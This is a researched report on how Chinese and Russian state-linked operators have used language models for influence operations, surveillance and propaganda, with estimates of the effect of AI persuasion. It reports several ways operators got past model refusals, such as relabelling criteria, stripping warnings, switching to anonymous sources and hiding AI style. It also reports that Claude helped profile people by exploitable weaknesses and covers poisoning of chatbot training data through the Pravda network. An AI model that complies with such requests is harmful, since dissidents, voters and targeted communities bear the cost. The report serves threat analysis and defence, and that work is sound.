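The agents coordinated more closely as they learned more, and knowing who their teammates were helped almost as much as planning together. An operator may therefore need to do little more than give the agents a list of their teammates' names.

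The forty targets were also language models, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, so their use of the hashtag doesn't show that people would have adopted it. Fifty rounds is a short test for Li's purpose, which requires a persona to stay in character for months while strangers question it.

The simulation also gives a reason to doubt that swarms will be hard to find. As the simulated agents coordinated better, their posts became more similar and they shared the same material closer together in time. Investigators look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to escape detection by varying their style and timing. An operator could tell the agents to do this, but they would lose some of the repetition that makes an opinion look popular.

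For a persona to persuade people, hiding who runs it may matter more than hiding that it is a machine. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot introduce itself as human to some people and as an AI to others, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. Suspicion about motives does seem to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less convincing when people thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation also helps people resist persuasion.

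### Illustration: from an experiment to a population

If an operator shows a million adults an advert inviting them to discuss politics with a chatbot, the effect on public opinion depends on how many people talk to it, how much attention they pay and how long the change in their views lasts. The figures for each come from different studies, so combining them gives only a rough estimate.

Chen and colleagues ran such an advert on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. It reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. They also asked 12 experts how much of a video advert's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and the median estimate was 14 per cent. The illustration takes the effect and its decay from the 2026 comparison with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to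 ten months, when the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect straight after a conversation | Measured in the experiment | 12.9 points |
| Lower attention outside a survey | 12.9 × 0.14 | 1.8 points |
| Decay, mostly over about ten months | 1.8 × (1.9 ÷ 12.9) | 0.27 points |
| Share of the audience that talks | 73 ÷ 8,253 | 0.88% |
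| Average change across the million | 0.27 × 0.0088 | 0.002 points |

About 8,800 people would talk to the chatbot, and average opinion across the million would move by 0.002 points on a 100-point scale. The 14 per cent figure is the least certain, because the experts were judging YouTube adverts and people who choose to talk may pay more attention. Removing both that discount and the decay, as if every conversation took place under survey conditions the day before a vote, raises the result to 0.11 points. That might matter in an extremely close contest, but a covert operator would probably get fewer conversations than a university that paid participants.

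Reach matters more than persuasiveness in this calculation. A model that was 50 per cent more persuasive would raise the result by half, while getting ten times as many people to talk to it would multiply the result by ten. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content in general. The most widely seen posts often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election, struggled to reach a wide audience. According to Schroeder and colleagues, one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

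Chatbots may not be a cheaper way to persuade voters than video adverts. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for the adverts. But the estimate for adverts assumes that only 1 per cent of their effect would survive, the lowest answer experts gave, while the estimate for chatbots assumes that all of it would. With the experts' median answer of 14 per cent, the adverts would cost about $7 per voter persuaded.

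The illustration fits a mass campaign better than a small one. In a closed forum of two hundred soldiers' relatives, a persona might talk to most of the members many times without buying an advert. The experiments don't show what months of such contact would do, because they tested short conversations with a partner participants had no reason to consider a friend.

### Reading the audience and learning from it

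Models are good at sorting large amounts of text, which is most of what opinion monitoring requires. The *Science* experiment gives indirect evidence of this. It used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and in a test the model's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Counting the forum posts that complain about military service is similar work. But an officer who wants that count still needs access to the forum, and the people who post there may not think like those who don't.

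Learning from the results is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues knew how much each participant's opinion had changed, which is far better feedback than any covert operator gets. Even so, training open-weight models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them measurably more persuasive. The reward model worked better, but it added only 0.6 points on average to the persuasive effect of leading commercial models.

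An operator mostly sees likes, replies and shares. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run millions of small tests on such reactions and spread whatever works. A swarm could become very good at attracting likes without changing any opinions. In the petition experiments, even an accurate measure of opinion would not have shown which strategy got people to act. The last stage of Chen Changxiao's method therefore depends on data that the operator may not be able to collect.

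### Forged media and planted text

The persuasion experiments described here tested AI only through text, so their results don't cover forged images, voices or video. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. This shows that people can make and publish them, but not how many voters believed them. Deceiving an officer by imitating a battlefield commander's voice, as the Chinese proposal suggests, would be harder because the officer can check the order over another channel.

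Attempts to corrupt AI systems, which NATO worries about, are also better documented than their results. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false articles can enter the data companies use to train models. They cite the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies the same articles across hundreds of web addresses and has few human readers. Whether this works depends largely on which pages a provider collects and keeps. Planting reports in news that a headquarters summarises with AI is a more immediate risk, because it doesn't require retraining the model.

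### Predicting and steering a commander

Reflexive control requires predicting what one particular person will do. The nearest evidence is the reward model, which predicted people's reactions well enough to improve some models' replies. But predictions slightly better than chance would be enough to raise an average over thousands of conversations, so this result doesn't show that a model can predict the decision of one particular general, which a planner would need to do to move an enemy brigade.

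A language model asked to imitate a particular general would have little to learn from. Most commanders leave few public records of their decisions, and they work from secret information with staff who challenge their thinking. The model could still produce a fluent imitation, but a planner could not easily tell whether it was accurate. The imitation might also resemble the generals in history books more than this general under pressure.

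Commanders also have more at stake than the people in the persuasion experiments, and they may be able to check what they are told. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants were almost as likely to suspect an accurate partner of lying as an inaccurate one, but they had nothing at stake and no obvious reason to check. In the earlier example of the capital and the port, a defender with a drone could look for troops near the capital before moving the brigade.

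An experiment could test at least part of this. Researchers could adapt NATO's proposed training exercise and randomly assign officers to receive false reports planned by a model, false reports planned by an experienced human, or no false reports. They could then count how many officers in each group send their reserve to the wrong place. The group without false reports is essential because some officers would make the mistake anyway.

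## How Chinese police and contractors have used language models

PLA writers imagine software that runs whole influence campaigns. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have caught using their models were mostly police, state security staff and private contractors. They used the models to write posts, but at least as much for office work such as translating, compiling files on people and writing reports for superiors.

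### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help in planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat report, links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The plan had six parts:

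1. Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi.
2. Send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration, from email accounts posing as foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and local internet users to build up pressure over the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

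ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts but left out Inner Mongolia, the original grievance. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

The hashtag was rare enough for OpenAI to search for. Investigators found a small number of uses on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, often by accounts created in late October. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a version of the hashtag in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese.

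Hardly anyone saw the posts. No version of the YouTube video had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically drew no reaction. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The refusal seems to have hindered the operators little, since the user had already worked out the main lines of attack. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that they probably used Chinese models running on their own computers instead, but the published evidence supports only a weaker conclusion. The posts don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, and one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user also wrote elsewhere that police teams ran Chinese models, but no published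 evidence ties a particular model to this campaign.

### What the police reports claimed

The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert influence and harassment directed at the Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 operators worked on such operations in the user's province alone, and other provinces had similar teams. The operators supposedly used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms and had over 100 tactics to choose from.

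The reports also described AI models that the police ran themselves for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

OpenAI checked what it could against public evidence.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
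|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August, when an X account also posted an obituary |
| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky before the real ones could join | Five accounts imitating the critic Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024 |
| They filed thousands of false complaints about Hui's posts on X | X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, for reasons OpenAI couldn't confirm |
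| They posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public evidence to check |
| 300 operators worked in one province | No independent confirmation |
| Teams tried out DeepSeek, Qwen and YOLO models | No independent confirmation |

People reporting to superiors have a reason to exaggerate, so the staffing figures may be inflated. The poor results the user recorded are more believable. In one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

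Shares are a poor measure of harassment, though, because a false complaint works if the platform restricts the account, and a fake obituary can frighten its subject even if few people see it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this but took it seriously, partly because the reports also described physical intimidation. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were genuine.

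Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now investigates misuse at OpenAI, told reporters that the effort was “industrialized”, according to Axios.

### Contractors and the paperwork of persuasion

Others doing secret work had already used an American chatbot to report on it. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write social media comments and then performance reviews of that work for their bosses.

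The Chinese market for managing public opinion helps explain why such paperwork matters. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces this market to the Party's fear of online criticism. Officials who mishandle a scandal can damage their careers, and a 2016 central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Police bureaus, courts, universities and hospitals now routinely buy monitoring services, often from private companies.

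Many of these companies also sell software for managing people who post comments on the government's behalf. One product's three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Ohlberg finds that even small cities with little foreign exposure increasingly want suppliers who can cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts. OpenAI believes that the operators of the first, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images that blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills, then posted them on X with links to real news stories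 about power prices.

The contractor's staff also asked ChatGPT to write insults to post at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the police user's colleagues had targeted too. ChatGPT refused. The staff also requested messages, written as if by Chinese immigrants, urging a former Chinese police officer on YouTube to talk about America's failings.

The team also used ChatGPT to edit its internal reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended creating believable personas with ordinary lives, establishing them through lifestyle posts, buying adverts, and repeatedly testing topics and audiences. Two members of Base 311, the PLA's influence unit, had published similar advice in 2018, but the contractor had a model to help write the posts.

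OpenAI could not determine who ran the second group, "Tech and Tariffs". The group's prompts covered subjects that concern China's police, such as protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The users had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. The cartoons were to show Donald Trump and never Xi Jinping. This precaution fits RAND's point about the risk to an officer whose model produces something the Party forbids.

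The same group asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor what "key persons" posted online. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. Fake X accounts connected to this group also posted false claims that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts.

OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale. That may be slightly too low for the data-centre group, whose posts OpenAI says appeared on several platforms, but most posts in both groups drew little or no reaction. OpenAI has a stake in the subject because it needs data centres and was itself a target. Its evidence shows that Chinese operators joined an argument Americans were already having about electricity prices, but not that they started it or changed its course.

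### Recruiting informants in Syria

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an operation meant to reach only a few people. A Chinese-speaking user of Claude tried to recruit informants with access to ethnic Uyghur units in the newly formed Syrian Army. Beijing designates these units as terrorists. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

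The operation went through the following steps:

1. **Collection.** Systems separate from Claude copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels.
2. **Sorting.** Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their connections.
3. **Selection.** Claude profiled people by weaknesses such as money troubles, separation from their families and disillusionment, and scored how approachable they were.
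4. **Approach.** Claude helped plan several days of contact, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in. The user offered some people money for reports on the units.
5. **Checking.** Claude played an Arabic-speaking expert who reviewed the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology.
6. **Handover.** Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a case officer.

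The user looked specifically for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could pressure those relatives, so the search is some of the better evidence that the user was linked to the state.

The same user had Claude help locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and draft bids for government surveillance contracts. Another plan combined mass complaints, bot accounts and attacks on the credibility of Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*.

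Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but it did most of the rest. Some of these tasks, such as translating a reply or checking a dialect, can look harmless by themselves. But Claude also helped sort people by how their debts or family separations might be exploited, and the purpose of that work should have been plain.

This case comes closer than any of the social media campaigns to the tailored persuasion that Chinese military authors describe. Using a model, someone who knew no Arabic could hold conversations in a regional dialect without a linguist. Anthropic describes attempts to recruit informants but doesn't report that anyone agreed.

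### Dossiers and daily briefings

The other Chinese state-linked cases in Anthropic's section on surveillance mostly involve watching people.

| Operator | What Claude produced | What it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Religious affairs intelligence desk | Files on Catholic cardinals, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, including possible leverage over them | Nothing reported |
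| City cyber police unit | Automated daily reports on politically sensitive incidents | Nothing reported |
| Police academy student | Guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", such as interrogation or close monitoring | The first request, but not a later one |
| Local state security bureau | Daily briefings on dissidents abroad and a staff manual on using AI | Nothing reported |
| Probable contractor for government clients | Briefings that rated 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day by political sensitivity | Nothing reported |

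The most alarming requests came from the state security bureau, which asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards worked inconsistently, and that in one case Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

Some of this work also involved propaganda. The contractor had Claude rewrite critical coverage in approved language, for example by putting quotation marks around "human rights violations". Some of the resulting recommendations used the vocabulary of the PLA's "three warfares". The files on religious leaders could also serve as the portraits of targets that make up the first stage of Chen Changxiao's method, although Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used them to write messages.

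Users apparently linked to Chinese government entities had tried similar things with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes their requests for help with profiling and bureaucratic work. OpenAI later wrote that one request was for a proposal to track the travel of people whom the authorities had classed as high-risk and connected to Uyghurs.

### GoLaxy's plans for automation

GoLaxy, a Beijing company in the public opinion business, has planned to automate much more of the process. Goldstein and Benson released its internal files through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents* (2025). An employee angry about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked the 399 pages, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

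The files describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, has analysed them, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the system's four parts:

- It follows political events and the stance of media outlets and social media accounts.
- It picks out targets. GoLaxy says it narrowed 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key people.
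- It writes and rewrites text in different styles for particular audiences.
- It publishes, comments and reposts through hundreds of fake accounts run from one dashboard.

This is close to the automated system that Li Bicheng proposed in 2019. The files also contain about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan, roughly one for every inhabitant, and 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians. One project would have sorted people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals. Another was to create at least 100 personas that could talk in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, a language widely spoken in Taiwan.

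A client list in the files includes Unit 61716, another name for Base 311. If the list is accurate, the PLA's influence unit has bought something from a company that builds persona software, though the list doesn't show that it bought GoPro.

GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere, and had not specially collected data on US officials. It also said it was an independent business with no government affiliation, which is hard to believe. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and Ohlberg notes that its chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute. Former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed the company's work for Chinese security agencies. After the newspaper asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to national security work from its website.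 But Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

The files also list 117 current and former members of Congress, all Republicans, but don't show how much GoLaxy knew about each one. The former officials had seen no evidence that GoLaxy ran influence operations in the United States.

There is less evidence that the system works. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already carrying out subtle, AI-driven influence operations. The New York Times reviewed the same files but could not tell whether the company had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. One campaign in the files used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, apparently with little effect.

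GoLaxy has said that DeepSeek improved its public opinion monitoring. The evidence that DeepSeek also runs GoLaxy's personas, as The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says, is weaker, because most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before GoLaxy's statement and before DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran. GoLaxy engineers named in the files followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts researchers have found were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The files contain complaints about limited funding and trouble creating fake people on Facebook. Because platforms had become good at spotting coordination, GoLaxy wanted each account to behave like a separate, ordinary person, which made adding accounts slower. Ohlberg assesses that most such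 systems in China still depend on human operators.

### Which steps used which models

In the table, "hosted model" means ChatGPT or Claude, and "local model" means one the operators ran themselves. The last column lists work for which the published accounts mention no language model.

| Step | Hosted model | Local model | No language model mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts and personal data | Claude automated web collection for a police unit | Claimed for police monitoring | Bulk copying of WhatsApp and Telegram messages for the Syria operation |
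| Profiling people | Claude, in Syria and for the religious affairs desk | Claimed by the police user | GoLaxy's older databases |
| Planning | Claude helped plan the recruitment; ChatGPT refused the Takaichi plan | Not shown | The police user's six-part draft |
| Writing messages | ChatGPT on data centres and tariffs; Claude in Arabic | Claimed by the police user | Not shown |
| Running accounts | Contractor asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins | Not shown | Human operators in the police teams |
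| Reporting to superiors | ChatGPT and Claude | Claimed by the police user | Not shown |
| Pressure in person | None | None | Interrogations, posters and impersonation of US officials |

The local column is based almost entirely on one user's reports. They are plausible because OpenAI had previously caught users in China who wanted to monitor social media with open-weight models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators were increasingly combining several models. Using a local model also prevents a foreign company from seeing the work.

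It is harder to explain why Chinese operators still use American models, which they can reach only by hiding their location. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the data-centre and tariff groups used its models. If the claims about DeepSeek and Qwen are true, the police user could have used those models, but still asked ChatGPT to polish the reports that described them.

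## How Russian state media and covert networks have used language models

Most posts in the Chinese cases had hardly any readers. Many Russian operators have had the same problem, but some used language models to produce content for outlets that already had an audience, including a radio station, state news services and a Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers.

### A radio station in the Central African Republic

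In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who relied on Claude for the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the city. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic links the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which it believes came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023.

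The user supplied topics and talking points, mostly in favour of Russia and the country's government and against France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The user told it to avoid the formatting habits of AI text so that the output would read like a local journalist's work. The operators also got Russian state material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

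Claude also wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure and contracts that required loyalty to the president and to “Russia and its contingent”. The user had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring gave weight to politics, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and continued.

The user also tracked opposition politicians and used original design files to forge communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal kept the names out of Claude's text, but someone who already knew them could have added them by hand.

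Anthropic puts the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the content daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. The local outlets are the best evidence for that rating, since the station was one of the operation's own channels. The case shows how much of a radio station's work one person can hand to a model. It doesn't show that using the model gained the station any listeners, because the station had been running for years before the user turned to Claude and Anthropic gives no listening figures.

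Anthropic started its investigation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner and its parent group, INPACT.

### Editing desks for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media.

| User | Claude's work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova | Russian-language articles based on Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts | RIA Novosti and a Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel, where one post had about 2,000 views |
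| Contractor with links to Russia | Articles in Latin American Spanish, based on Telegram posts | Sputnik en Español and a supposedly independent Telegram channel |
| State media employee | Tickers, captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for RT's English-language newsroom | On air at least once |
| User writing for African audiences | Social media text | Sputnik Africa's X account, word for word |

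Much of this is sub-editing that any newsroom might give to a model. The deception was mainly in the sourcing, because several outlets would repeat a story that came from Russia and so appear to confirm it independently. The former editor used such a chain to spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In one of the state media cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

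Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude. The users already had professional editors and established channels, so Claude probably helped them mainly by saving staff time.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million Telegram subscribers. Some of the accounts' output appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also generated batches of short comments in English, which X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar then posted. On Telegram, one of these accounts sometimes quoted another, so that two comments from the same batch looked like a conversation.

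One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The company published figures for the most and least viewed tweets.

| | Followers | Views | Views per 100 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed tweet | Over 600,000 | Over 150,000 | About 25 |
| Least viewed tweet | 827 | 57 | About 7 |

OpenAI concludes that the size of the account probably mattered more than AI authorship. The figures fit this, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining factor of three or four must have another cause, such as timing, reposts or a better tweet.

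The seven texts differed, and the operators may have given the best one to the biggest account, so this comparison is not a controlled test. OpenAI counted followers in January 2026, not when the accounts posted, and views can come from bots. ChatGPT wrote all the tweets, so the comparison can't show whether human writers would have done better or worse. A proper test would assign texts to accounts at random and include some written by people. The batch does show that machine-written text can reach a large audience through an account that already has one, which is consistent with the experiments that found exposure mattered more than persuasiveness.

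The same user asked ChatGPT to translate and edit sales pitches for work in Africa. The services included networks of amplifying accounts and paid articles in French-language media. One proposal was for an election interference team with local agents and large public events. A plan for Madagascar included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans. It rated the operation at the top of Category Three because the operation's posts spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet picked them up.

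### An invented academic and a dubious institute

A much smaller operation, which OpenAI named "No Bell", received a higher rating. The user wrote about African politics with ChatGPT, sometimes following corrections in Russian that they said came from their manager. The name refers to an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user wanted to publish it to annoy Donald Trump's team.

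Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no trace of Godsin in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive. The author photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Someone had removed the dashes from one article to hide the use of AI, leaving a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian website.

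One of the Facebook pages run by the "No Bell" operation had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because real news sites had published its articles. It placed Rybar, which had hundreds of times as many followers, one category lower. Operations rank higher on the scale if they get their material past editors, and a plausible academic title was apparently enough to persuade several editors to publish No Bell's articles.

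The International Burke Institute used the same method on a larger scale. It describes itself as an expert community in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia and criticises Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) identified it as the centre of a covert campaign whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clue to their nationality.

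They used ChatGPT mostly for posts promoting the institute and for replies to real writers on Substack. The institute's articles and country reports came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies. One copied a study of migration policy co-written by Kate Hooper, but carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called their three-party government the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine had probably translated the text from a Slavic language.

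Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed as experts at least three current and former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF, which the institute listed as a partner, denied any connection. The institute rejects the allegations and told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and credits its sources in full, which seems inconsistent with the 34 copies. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

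Using a lead from OpenAI, Meta removed the campaign's accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes invented analysts and former officials who had AI-generated photographs and spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. The operators had also uploaded fabricated papers by nonexistent authors to academic hosting sites. They spent about $6,400 on adverts, but their Facebook pages and Instagram accounts had only about 400 followers in total, or about $16 per follower. Their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

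Meta found that every covert network in the same report used some generative AI. One network, which Meta attributes to the state-linked Russian organisation ANO Dialog, tried to help a pro-Russian billionaire's party in Armenia's June 2026 election. Its operators made videos in which an invented person's face matched the profile photo. Meta says it still finds such networks through their behaviour and technical traces, which AI does little to hide, but its evidence covers only the networks it has found. Using more AI has not reliably brought more readers. An earlier Russian-linked operation, "Stop News", added AI video and combined several AI tools, but OpenAI found that its main account for Africa had only 172 followers.

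### One website before and after it adopted a model

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a model adds. It examines a single website, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied stories from RT, The Gateway Pundit (a right-wing American site) and a few others, and replaced the source's name with their own. Around 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media.

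The operators inadvertently revealed the change by publishing some of the model's notes along with the articles. One note mentioned a “cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians”. Others contained importance scores for source stories, so the operators probably used the model to select stories as well as to rewrite them.

The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Its topic scores run from 0 to 1 and compare June with October.

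| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day | 1 (baseline) | 2.4 |
| Mix of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline. Using the two slow months instead would have made the increase look larger.

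Entropy measures the mix of topics in an article. Software estimates what share *p* of the article belongs to each of 28 topics, then calculates −Σ *p* log *p*. The result is zero if the whole article is about one topic, and rises as the shares become more even. Wack and colleagues read the higher average as a sign that the site covered more subjects, but it only shows that individual articles became more mixed. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would still average zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site covered more subjects.

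The researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten written by people before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also insignificant. The operators had more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

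Other things may have changed at the same time. The operators could have hired more people, and Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch. The increase in coverage of guns and crime persisted when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but such controls can't rule out that the operators changed their plans. The study also didn't measure how many people read the site.

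DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The rewritten news served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when a story like that appeared.

### The Pravda network and the chatbots

Pro-Russian networks can also aim their articles at chatbots. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites publishes in dozens of languages and put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and attributes it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to a NewsGuard text in the AI Incident Database.

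Writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network publishes for chatbots rather than people. This tactic, now called "LLM grooming", would be a civilian version of Leonenko's idea of using reflexive control on computers.

False articles can enter a model's training data directly or through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. A chatbot with web search might also find the false articles while answering a question.

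NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of responses, refuted them in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in the rest. As evidence of intent, NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that “we can actually change worldwide AI”. Dougan was boasting, and people who run Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

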